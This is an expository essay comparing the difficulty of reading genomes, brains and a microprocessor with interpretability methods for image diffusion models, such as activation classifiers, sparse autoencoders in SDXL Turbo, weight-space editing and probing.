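Height is an example of a trait whose genetic influences are spread widely across the genome. To find them, geneticists look at places in the DNA where people commonly differ and check whether people with one version are taller on average than people with another. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, the first three studies of this kind covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 locations, which together explained about 5% of the variation in height. A 2010 study of over 180,000 people increased the total to 180 locations, which explained about 10%. Twin studies estimate that around 80% of the variation is inherited, as *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* points out, so most of the inherited variation was still unexplained.

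Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, used data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently linked to height. *Development and validation of a polygenic risk score for height* reports that these variants lie in 7,209 separate regions of the genome. Among people of European ancestry, they account for nearly all the inherited variation in height that common variants can explain, according to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*. If they all contributed equally, each would account for less than 0.01 per cent of that variation.

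Geneticists found these 12,111 variants by comparing millions of people, without working out what the DNA means. The resulting list of associations helps them predict height from DNA, but it does not explain how any one variant makes a person taller. The networks that predict facts about a model from its weights have the same limitation.

Mitchell and Cheney also note that most variants are associated with several traits, and that the effect of one variant can depend on which others are present. Breeders regularly change one trait without changing the average of the others, even though these overlaps seem to imply that any change to one trait should disturb many others.

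A combination of genetic variants can change one trait alone because the variants' effects on other traits cancel. Suppose one variant makes cattle 1 mm taller and their milk slightly fattier, and another makes them 1 mm taller and their milk less fatty by the same amount. Neither variant affects only height, but cattle with both are 2 mm taller and their milk is unchanged. Mitchell and Cheney compare this to models that generate faces, in which users can change a person's age or add glasses without altering the rest of the face, even though no single latent variable stands for age or glasses.

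The genetic evidence only partly supports the view that weights are unreadable. It supports the claim that single elements rarely have a single meaning, but it also shows that combinations can have separate and predictable effects. Long before anyone could read DNA, breeders were finding those combinations by selecting animals and observing their offspring.

### Searching for a memory in the brain

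The psychologist Karl Lashley spent about thirty years looking for the engram, the place where the brain stores a memory. He trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested them again. The rats' performance depended mainly on how much cortex he had removed and hardly on which part. In his 1950 essay *In Search of the Engram*, he admitted that he had mostly learned where the memory was not.

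Lashley's results are consistent with memory being spread over the whole cortex, but they don't prove that it is. A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, smell and touch, so it may still manage after losing the area that handles one of them. His cuts also removed every cell in an area, whether or not it had anything to do with the maze. Engineers can prune a network far more selectively, by setting chosen weights to zero.

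Later researchers looked for particular cells instead of a particular area. In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues made mice recall a fear by switching on cells that had been active when the mice learned it. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory of a Spatial–Temporal Event?* describes the design, which works in three stages:

1. The mice are genetically altered so that strongly active neurons in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, make a protein that responds to blue light. A drug in the mice's food blocks this.
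2. The researchers withdraw the drug and give each mouse an electric shock to the feet in an unfamiliar box. The neurons that are active at the time now make the light-sensitive protein.
3. The researchers restore the drug, move the mouse to a different box where nothing bad has happened, and shine blue light into its brain through an optical fibre. The marked neurons fire and the mouse freezes, as frightened mice do.

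Later experiments suggest that the light itself did not frighten the mice. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus granule neuron subpopulations* reports that mice without the light-sensitive protein did not freeze more when the light was on. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers marked cells in mice that were 17 days old and tested the mice at 63 days, after they had naturally forgotten the shock. Light made them freeze again. It did not do this to mice that had spent the same time in the box without a shock, although they had just as many marked cells.

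Other experiments changed what a mouse remembered or stopped it from remembering. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists one in which blocking the marked cells weakened the mouse's fear. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews work on false memories. Researchers marked the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, then reactivated them while giving the mouse shocks somewhere else. The mouse was later afraid of the harmless box.

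These results show that Lashley was only partly wrong. Specific cells do take part in a specific memory, but they aren't all in one place. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* extended the search and confirmed such cells in several regions, some of which needed a different rhythm of light pulses.

The researchers controlled a memory without being able to read it. They knew the marked cells were linked to a shock in a box only because they had given the shock themselves. Given a mouse with marked cells and an unknown past, they could switch on the cells and watch what the mouse did, but they could not work out the memory by inspecting the connections in its brain. The equivalent for an image generator would be recording activations during a known event and reproducing them later, without interpreting the weights.

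### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Even a small circuit can be hard to understand from its parts. In a crab's stomach, a few neurons produce a rhythm by firing in bursts one after another. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit with different connection strengths and cell properties. They found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm.

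Later simulations give an idea of how much circuits with similar rhythms can differ. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simplified model circuits chosen because their rhythms were alike in order and timing. Across the set, seven of each circuit's 15 settings varied over more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed. An investigator who knew only the rhythm could infer very little about those seven values.

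The reordered and rescaled weights files are also alike only in what they produce, but they produce the same output for every possible input. No test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart, and an investigator who cares only about what the model draws doesn't need to. The crab circuits match only under the conditions in which someone compared them. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that disturbing them, for instance by injecting a current, can expose differences that don't appear in their normal activity. Two image generators that give similar pictures for a hundred ordinary prompts are more like the crab circuits, because they may give different pictures for the next prompt.

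### How far a wiring diagram predicts activity

Neuroscientists can also try to predict a brain's activity from its connectome, a complete map of the connections in all or part of the brain. A connectome is the closest thing biology has to a weights file, but it leaves out much of what a simulation needs. According to *Connectomes*, researchers must infer whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, estimate the connection's strength from the number of contact points between the two cells, and assume a rule for how each neuron responds to its inputs.

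Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much these gaps matter in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They used two simulated networks with identical connections. The "teacher" represented a real brain. The "student" lacked the teacher's cell properties and had to learn to behave like it. The shared connections were often not enough, and the student's activity could differ greatly from the teacher's. When the student also had recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the rest. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* likewise describes the theoretical work as showing that a fixed wiring diagram permits many patterns of activity and that a few recordings can be used to distinguish between them.

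The map can reveal more when researchers know what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the measured connections of the fruit fly's visual system and set its unknown properties by training it to detect motion. The training task supplied much of the information missing from the map, and the model predicted how real neurons responded in many earlier experiments.

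The obstacle Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found does not apply to image generators. Their student failed because it lacked the teacher's cell properties, whereas an investigator with a generator's weights and architecture has everything needed to compute its activations. The investigator still has to understand those activations, a problem the experiment did not address.

### What neuroscientists expect from a preserved brain

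Memories do seem to resemble weights in one respect. People can keep their long-term memories through surgery in which doctors cool the body until electrical activity in the brain stops, so the memories must depend on some lasting structure. An image generator similarly keeps what it has learned while its weights are stored unused on a disk.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about how the brain physically stores memories and whether anyone could read them. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths. The respondents were much more divided on whether it would be possible in theory to extract at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, from a perfect static record of the brain's structure,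 including its molecules, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing.

The respondents also estimated the chance that a well-preserved dead brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. For a full simulation that reproduced the original brain's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40% if scientists had only the preserved brain and general knowledge of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded from that brain while it was alive.

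The survey records opinions, and its response rates were low, at 12.1% among specialists in engrams and 7.3% among people who had presented at a large neuroscience conference. Respondents disagreed about whether a static record would contain all the necessary information, which is not in doubt for image generators. Many thought it might not, and 46.5% chose measurements of changing brain activity as one of the things that might be missing. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that neuroscientists have not agreed which physical feature, if any, does for memory what a three-letter unit of DNA does for proteins.

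### The microprocessor test

Geneticists and neuroscientists have learned most by changing something and observing the effect, or by comparing cases that already differ. Breeders select animals, geneticists compare people with different variants, and neuroscientists remove tissue, inject currents and switch cells on with light. A microprocessor is a useful check on these methods because its workings are fully known, unlike those of a genome or a brain.

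In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of the chip's transistors, the switches it is made of, and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any one of them, far more than anyone can do with a brain.

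Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and may then send two numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to this description.

Jonas and Kording first disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three games still reached its first picture. About 45% of the transistors made no difference, 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and another 186 were necessary for only one. These 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need in a particular way while starting up. A neuroscientist who saw a similar result in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the parts were specialized for Donkey Kong.

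They then looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a type of image. They found some with a strong relationship, but none of the five they examined in detail had a direct role in setting the brightness. The activity probably reflected different stages of the game.

Methods that used many transistors at once did somewhat better. One tested whether activity in one part of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory.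 Both signals are important, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip computes. A method that sorted transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

The test was harsh in some ways. The simulation only started the games and nobody played them, so the chip never did much of what it can do. Jonas and Kording also judged their results against a complete explanation, and a neuroscientist might be content with less. They thought the disabling experiment would have worked much better if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. They also thought a good theory would have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They believed neuroscientists could come to understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches the field was using.

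*A dynamical perspective* applies the warning to gene regulation, where researchers have measured vast numbers of single cells but often still can't explain how the genes control one another. It recommends following cells over time and combining large-scale measurement with large-scale manipulation of genes.

The same applies to image generators. If removing one unit stops a generator from drawing cats but leaves its bicycles and lighthouses intact, the unit may not be specific to cats. It might contribute to fur of any kind, which prompts for bicycles and lighthouses would never show.

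### Where the comparison fails

Genetics and neuroscience support the claim that complex systems often store information indirectly and spread it over shared parts. But image generators differ from living things, mostly in ways that make the generators easier to study.

An embryo builds its own decoder as it grows. The fertilised egg supplies the first proteins that act on the DNA, and some stretches of the DNA are packed away where proteins cannot reach them. As the cells divide, they make new proteins and open or close other stretches, so different cells use the same DNA differently. Mitchell and Cheney consider this a crucial difference from machine learning. Someone with an extinct animal's complete DNA sequence would still need a suitable egg, and the surrounding physics and chemistry, to find out what the sequence produces. A diffusion model does not build its decoder as it runs, so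 an investigator with the weights and the architecture has the whole decoder.

An investigator can also run a generator repeatedly with the same prompt and noise, and record every activation exactly at every step. They can then change a single weight in a copy and compare its activations with the original's. A mouse, by contrast, can experience its first shock only once. In the experiments on fear memories, the researchers typically withdrew the drug a day before the shock, so they may also have marked cells that had been active for some other reason.

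Genomes are in one way easier to compare than networks. People inherit their DNA from common ancestors, so geneticists can examine the same position in millions of people. Separately trained networks usually start from different random weights, so the thousandth weight in one generator doesn't correspond to the thousandth weight in another unless both were adapted from the same original model.

The difficulty of reading genomes and brains is weak evidence that networks are unreadable, because much of that difficulty comes from missing measurements, noise, and experiments that nobody can repeat exactly. Image generators have none of these problems. The microprocessor study is stronger evidence for the sceptics, because Jonas and Kording had the same perfect access to the chip that an investigator has to a generator, and their methods still missed how the chip worked. They could also check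 their answers against the engineers' description, but no such description exists for what a generator has learned.

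## The case that a generator can be read with the right instruments

Jonas and Kording studied a microprocessor largely one transistor at a time and did not recover its design. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, look for directions in activation space and would say that a single transistor, neuron or weight is the wrong unit to study.

At each location in the image, a layer with 1,280 units produces 1,280 activations. These are the coordinates of a point in a 1,280-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions between the activations. In the superposition example, the direction for "lighthouse" was −0.5 of the first neuron for every 0.87 of the second. Multiplying each activation by its proportion and adding the results measures how strongly the layer represents the corresponding feature, but the proportions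 are hard to find in a real generator.

### Depth from flat pictures

An investigator who already knows which concept to look for can train an activation classifier, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) used this method to test whether Stable Diffusion v1.4 works out the depth of a scene, even though its developers trained it on flat pictures without any information about distance.

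They generated 1,000 images and discarded those that were corrupted, offensive or without depth, such as black-and-white comic art, which left 617. Two existing programs supplied the labels. TRACER marked the pixels of the main object, and MiDaS estimated how near each part of the scene was. Chen and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each of 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps. To estimate depth at location $(i,j)$, the classifier computes

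$$\hat d_{ij}=w\cdot a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the list of activations at that location and $w$ is a learned list of numbers, the same for every location. So $w$ is a direction, and the estimate is how far the activations point along it. To separate the main object from the background, the classifier computes two such scores and picks the larger.

Chen and colleagues scored the outlines of objects with the Dice coefficient, $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the pixels that the classifier and TRACER assign to the object. Perfect agreement gives 1 and no overlap gives 0. On 371 held-out images, classifiers using layers in the second half of the network averaged 0.85 at the last step, and the average depth error was 0.47. Classifiers trained on a network with random weights scored 0.30 at best for outlines and had a depth error of at least 0.95, so having many arbitrary activations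 is not enough for these results.

The information appears early in the activations. A classifier could use them to outline the main object at the second step, when the picture still looked like noise and TRACER found nothing in it. In one example, the layout of a hotel room was recognisable in the activations by step 5, but MiDaS could not recover it from the picture until step 11.

A classifier can read information from a generator's activations even if the generator never uses it. To test whether the generator does use it, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of an object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the classifier's output matched the shifted outline, then let the generator continue with the same prompt and starting noise. Across 1,855 attempts, the object in the new picture matched the shifted outline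 with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69. If the object had stayed where it was, the median would have been 0.46, because a large object still overlaps its own shifted outline. A similar experiment on depth reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

Changing activations along these directions moves objects, although 0.69 is well short of a perfect match. The method's main limitation is that somebody has to think of each concept and label examples of it first, and nobody can list in advance everything a generator has learned.

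### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It relies on the same assumption as the theory of superposition, that a layer represents many features but only a few of them are present at once. An investigator first runs the generator on a large number of prompts and records the activations $h$ of one layer. A second network then compresses each $h$ into a short list of active features and tries to rebuild it:

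$$s=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{act}})\big),\qquad h'=W^{\text{dec}}s+b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ produces one score for each feature in the dictionary. TopK sets all but the $k$ highest scores to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative ones, which gives the sparse code $s$. Each column of the decoder matrix $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activations $h'$ are a sum of at most $k$ directions, each multiplied by its score. The offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{act}}$ are learned constants. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$.

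Suppose the two neurons in the earlier example have activations of −1 and 1.73. With the right dictionary and both offsets at zero, the scores are −1 for "bicycle", 2 for "lighthouse" and −1 for "snow". If $k$ is 1, the autoencoder keeps only the 2, so a single score with a clear meaning represents two activations that meant little by themselves. The decoder multiplies the lighthouse direction (−0.5, 0.87) by 2, which gives back −1 and 1.73.

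Training finds the right dictionary because any other leaves a larger error. If each image contains only one of the three features, every pair of activations lies along one of three arrows. An autoencoder with three directions and $k$ = 1 can rebuild every pair exactly only if its directions match those arrows. Training doesn't use the words "bicycle", "lighthouse" or "snow", so someone has to work out afterwards which direction stands for which feature.

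Some features may never enter the top $k$ for any input, so training doesn't update them. Developers often add a second term to the error that trains these "dead" features to rebuild whatever the active ones missed.

### A tiger texture in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, applied this method to SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four steps. Its denoising network has 11 blocks with cross-attention layers. They picked the four that most affect the picture and trained a separate autoencoder on each block's update (its output minus its input).

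They ran the generator on 1.5 million captions. For each block, every picture gave 256 lists of 1,280 activations, one list per location, for a total of 384 million lists. One version of the autoencoders had a dictionary of 5,120 features, at most ten of which could be active at any location. This version explained 59% to 74% of the variation in the updates, depending on the block. Allowing more active features raised this share.

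One of the features, number 4977 in a block near the end of the network, shows how a direction gets a meaning.

The first step is to find out when the feature is active. Surkov and colleagues ranked generated pictures by the feature's average activation across all locations. Among the pictures in the top 5% were a white tiger in the snow, a tiger next to a bottle, and a mural of a tiger on a building. A heat map can also show where in each picture the feature is active.

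The second step is to name the feature. Surkov and colleagues called this one the "tiger texture feature". For another block, near the middle of the network, they used the language model GPT-4o to name the features. They gave it pictures that did not activate a feature, pictures that activated it more and more strongly, and copies showing only the active regions. Some of the resulting names are specific, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", while others are vague, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". GPT-4o's names for features in the other three blocks were not good enough to use.

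The third step is to change the feature and look at the picture. If $u_{ij}$ is the block's update at location $(i,j)$ and $f$ is the feature's direction, the changed update is

$$u'_{ij}=u_{ij}+A_{ij}f$$

where $A_{ij}$ sets how much of the feature to add at that location. Surkov and colleagues built an app in which a user paints the region by hand. They added the tiger texture to the face of a pirate and to a cat, leaving out the cat's ears.

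The full Stable Diffusion XL model needed a different procedure. At each step, it predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Adding the tiger-texture feature to both computations largely cancelled its effect, and no texture was visible even at double strength. Adding it to the computation with the prompt and subtracting it from the one without worked best. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the feature did nothing.

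A single feature could be a lucky find, so Surkov and colleagues also tested the named features as a group. They used CLIP to score how well each feature's name matched a set of pictures. The average score was 0.21 for pictures that strongly activated the feature and 0.12 for random pictures. Pictures generated from the names themselves scored 0.25, which is roughly the highest score to expect. When the researchers used an empty prompt and turned on one feature while turning off the others in its block, the resulting pictures scored 0.19, nearly as high as pictures in which the feature was strongly active without intervention.

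The names were less reliable at predicting when a feature would be active. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from 100 captions that resembled its name. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the pictures, compared with 6% for the random baseline. Some of the failures may be due to bad names, and others to the generator not drawing what the caption described.

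The features also suggest what different parts of the network do. Surkov and colleagues suggest that one block sets the composition, another adds details and a third fills in colour, texture and style. They are less sure about the fourth, where most changes had very subtle effects. When they counted which features mattered for different kinds of edits, the results supported the roles they had proposed for the detail and style blocks. Few of those features came from the composition block, which surprised them because changing that block's features by hand had strong effects.

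### Following features across denoising steps

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on pictures made in a single step, but the features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in Stable Diffusion XL, which typically uses 20 or more steps. Applying the same dictionary at each step shows which features are active at that step, but doesn't distinguish what has just entered the picture from what was already there.

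Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, address this by removing what they can predict from earlier in the process. They recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points, ten steps apart, while it generated each of 50,000 training images. For each point after the first, they computed

$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

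where $a_i$ is the list of activations at point $i$, rescaled to a common range, and $W_i$ and $b_i$ come from a linear regression on the activations at the point before. The remainder $r_i$ is what the regression could not predict. The regressions explained 67% of the variation in activations after the first point, so most of what a layer computes late in the process follows from what it computed earlier.

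Yeung and colleagues then trained a single autoencoder on the first activations together with the five remainders. Suppose a necklace enters the picture between the third and fourth points and stays there. It would show up in the original activations at every point from the fourth onwards, but it shows up mainly once in the remainders, so a feature for it can indicate when it entered. Of the 3,840 features in the dictionary, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% without the regression.

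To test whether the features record timing, Yeung and colleagues changed the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They used 290 pairs of prompts, which gave 1,160 cases. A classifier then used the change in the sparse code to predict when the switch had happened. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Design of the autoencoder | Can follow one feature across steps | Correct with all features | Correct with the best five features | Variation in activations explained |
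|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dictionary for first activations and remainders | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| One dictionary for the original sequence of activations | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| A separate dictionary for each point, on remainders | No | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| The same dictionary applied at each point | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% |

When all features are used, separate dictionaries do best, because each feature belongs to one point in time and shows the time whenever it is active. But an investigator can't follow a feature from one point to the next without matching up the dictionaries. The new design lets an investigator both tell the time from the features and follow a feature between points, but it rebuilds the original activations less accurately.

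Yeung and colleagues also found the right point in 60% of cases without training a classifier, by looking up when each of the five features that changed most usually acts. In a Diffusion Transformer, a generator with a different architecture, a classifier using five features was right 62% of the time, compared with 54% for a rival method and 33% for guessing.

These results come from one layer of each generator. Yeung and colleagues trained only one autoencoder of each design, so it is unknown how much the numbers would vary between training runs. Their method shows when a change happened but doesn't explain it, and they don't establish what the features mean or whether the generator uses them.

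### A shared toolkit

Researchers often write new code for each generator they study, which makes their results hard to compare. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, offer an open-source toolkit that works on the text encoder, the denoising network and the decoder that produces the final image. Existing toolkits such as TransformerLens were mainly designed for language models. DreamReader supports four kinds of work:

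- **Localisation** alters or switches off chosen parts of the model at chosen steps and ranks them by their effect on the picture.
- **Steering** finds a direction for a concept and adds it to the activations.
- **Stitching** trains a small network to translate activations from one model into those of another, or from one part of a model into those of another part.
- **Sparse autoencoders** come with tools for training them and for changing the features they find.

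Users describe an experiment in a settings file, and the toolkit records the model version, random seeds and every change made to the activations, so that others can repeat it.

Prakash and colleagues' own experiments had mixed results. In one, they tried to make SDXL Turbo add spectacles to people and characters by learning a small change to its activations from about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles. For the lion Simba, the change worked in the early blocks of the network. For Jack Sparrow, it worked best in the late blocks, but the score for how well the picture matched its prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.25. Other prompts remained difficult. In another experiment, they made a child look sad using a direction taken from a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and translated for the original model. These examples are evidence that the tools can work, but they don't establish a success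 rate.

### Reading the weights themselves

All of these methods read activations, so somebody has to run the generator first. The names of the features also depend on its pictures, since nobody could have called feature 4977 a tiger texture without seeing what activates it. The test proposed earlier lets an investigator use any tool but not generate pictures, so the investigator would have the feature's direction but couldn't name it.

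*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024) comes closer to reading weights directly. Its method, weights2weights, starts with about 65,000 copies of a generator based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each fine-tuned on pictures of a different artificial person so that it could draw that person in new situations. The fine-tuning used LoRA adapters that change only the query and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, so about 100,000 numbers are enough to describe each copy.

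A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the directions in which the 65,000 lists differ most. The researchers kept the first 1,000. Each person came with labels for attributes such as male or female, and for each attribute the researchers trained a linear classifier that takes only the weights as input. This classifier provides a direction $n$ along which the attribute changes, so they could edit a model by computing

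$$\theta_{\text{edit}}=\theta+\alpha n$$

where $\theta$ is the copy's list of weights and $\alpha$ is the size of the change. The result is a new model that draws the same person with, for example, a beard in every picture. The edits also preserved the person's identity better than asking for the change in the prompt. On a score of how recognisable the person remained, an edit to the eyes got 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the prompt. For a change of gender, the scores were 0.45 and 0.39.

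The researchers could also choose random values for the 1,000 components, within the range found in the copies, to create models of people who were not in the collection. They found similar spaces for breeds of dog and types of car.

This does read the weights, and it works because all 65,000 copies started from the same model, so their weights correspond. The directions describe how the copies differ from one another but don't explain how the original model draws a beard, and finding them took 65,000 training runs. Heo and colleagues' method, which predicts labels for adapters from their weights, also learns from a collection of related models.

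Singular value decomposition needs only one model. It rewrites a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each part measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $\sigma_i$, and outputs that amount of the direction $u_i$. Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2). It amplifies the first direction by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 2, although neither number appears in the matrix.

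The decomposition also gets around the freedom, described earlier, to multiply the query matrix by an invertible matrix $M$ and correct the key matrix to match. The scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, where $M$ cancels:

$$(W_Q M)\,(W_K M^{-T})^{T}=W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^{T}=W_Q W_K^{T}$$

Decomposing this product therefore gives the same strengths for every equivalent file, and if the strengths are all different, it also gives the same directions, except for their signs. In a cross-attention layer, each part of the decomposition pairs a direction in the image activations with a direction in the text embedding. An investigator could look for words whose embeddings point in the text direction, which requires running the text encoder but not the image generator.

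Superposition limits what the decomposition can reveal, because the directions it finds are always perpendicular, whereas features in superposition overlap and outnumber the dimensions. For the matrix with the three arrows for "bicycle", "lighthouse" and "snow", both strengths are 1.22, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are an equally good answer. The result doesn't show that there are three features or where their arrows point. A sparse autoencoder can find all three, but only because it is trained on the activations, which show what features occur together.

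### Objections to sparse autoencoders

The most thorough criticism comes from research on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and concludes that researchers often need to separate four claims: that an autoencoder recovers the true features, that people describe those features correctly, that the model uses them, and that they are useful for some task. Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the others.

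One objection is that features can look meaningful even when a network has learned nothing. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison in which autoencoders got similar overall interpretability scores on trained and randomised language models in several settings. This may be because an untrained network still passes on patterns in its input, so a feature can respond to similar inputs just because they are similar. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the feature.

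For image generators, the experiment on depth partly addresses this problem. Chen and colleagues ran the same control and found a large gap between trained and random networks, but they tested activation classifiers, not sparse autoencoders. Surkov and colleagues compared their features with single neurons, other directions and random pictures, but none of these comparisons rules out the problem. Stronger evidence for their features is that changing one changes the picture in the expected way. A network with random weights could not show this effect because it cannot produce recognisable pictures.

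Another objection is that an autoencoder starts from random numbers, so two training runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. A feature that appears in only one of them may reflect the autoencoder more than the generator. Surkov and colleagues mention early results from language models in which different runs found largely the same features. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend checking for this agreement but add that a feature found in every run can still have the wrong description.

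The autoencoder's settings matter too. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues report, researchers created artificial data from 128 known features so they could check the answers. An autoencoder recovered 98.4% of the features when 20 could be active at once, but only 23.4% when 50 could. Allowing more active features improved the reconstructions in SDXL Turbo, but this experiment shows that it can make the features themselves worse. The exact percentages don't carry over to real networks, where nobody knows the true features.

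Simple methods sometimes do as well as sparse autoencoders, or better. To control which language Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered in, researchers averaged its activations for different languages and steered it with the difference between the averages. This scored 84.5, while the same procedure with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap.

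Surkov and colleagues made a similar comparison for images and got more favourable results. They generated two pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as a bunny and a pig with big eyes, and transferred features from one to the other. They wanted the edited picture to match the new prompt while staying close to the original. Sparse autoencoder features did this better than single neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, which often reappeared elsewhere. However, transferring whole activations was also highly effective and requires no autoencoder.

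The objection most relevant to the interventions is that a successful edit can act through a route the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case in which researchers changed a language model's answer by editing one direction. That direction combined a part that was related to the concept but had no effect on the output with a part that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the answer by passing a signal from the first part to the second, a connection the model had never used before. The edits that moved objects in Stable Diffusion or added tiger texture to a cat could have worked the same way. To rule this out, researchers would have to trace how the generator uses the direction when nobody edits it.

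If researchers edit a picture by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they lose everything the autoencoder missed, and that loss may also change the picture. Surkov and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the feature's direction to the original activations.

Defenders can concede much of this and still find sparse autoencoders useful. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise researchers who know what they are looking for to start with an ordinary classifier or a simple direction. An autoencoder is more valuable when nobody knows what to look for, or when the same dictionary can help with many questions. The tiger texture, for example, was found without anyone having to search for it.

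In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) fix the concepts before training. They wrote 1,500 prompts that combined concepts such as blond hair, a boat and a hat, and gave each concept its own ten numbers in the sparse code. These numbers are zero when a prompt lacks the concept and the same in every prompt that has it. Training then finds the values that best rebuild the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Nobody has to work out afterwards which concept each part of the code represents.

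They tested this by swapping brown hair for blond in scenes where the training prompts had never included a blond character with blue eyes. They checked more than 50 images, and the hair changed correctly in every one. They admit that hair colour may be an easy case and that some edits changed other parts of the picture. Their method works on the text embedding before it reaches the denoising network, so the test shows that "blond hair" has a separate place in the encoded prompt, but not how the generator draws it.

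## The case for probing: inferring content from inputs and outputs

To find out whether a generator can draw a blond character on a boat, a user can ask it for twenty pictures and look at them. This takes a minute and requires no dictionary of features. Many questions about a generator's content are similar. A company wants to know whether its product will draw a competitor's logo, and an illustrator wants to know whether typing her name produces pictures in her style. Neither could get an answer from a description of the directions in one layer until somebody worked out which pictures would result.

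Probing also avoids the problem of equivalent files. The reordered and rescaled weights files gave the same output for every input, so a test of outputs gives the same result for all of them, without anyone first agreeing on a convention. Researchers can also run the same test on generators with different architectures, whereas the tiger-texture direction in SDXL Turbo has no meaning in another model's coordinates.

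Outsiders have no alternative to probing when they study a closed generator. Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) point out in *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* that outsiders do not know a proprietary model's precise parameters and have limited access to its training data, but can still study its tendencies by prompting it repeatedly.

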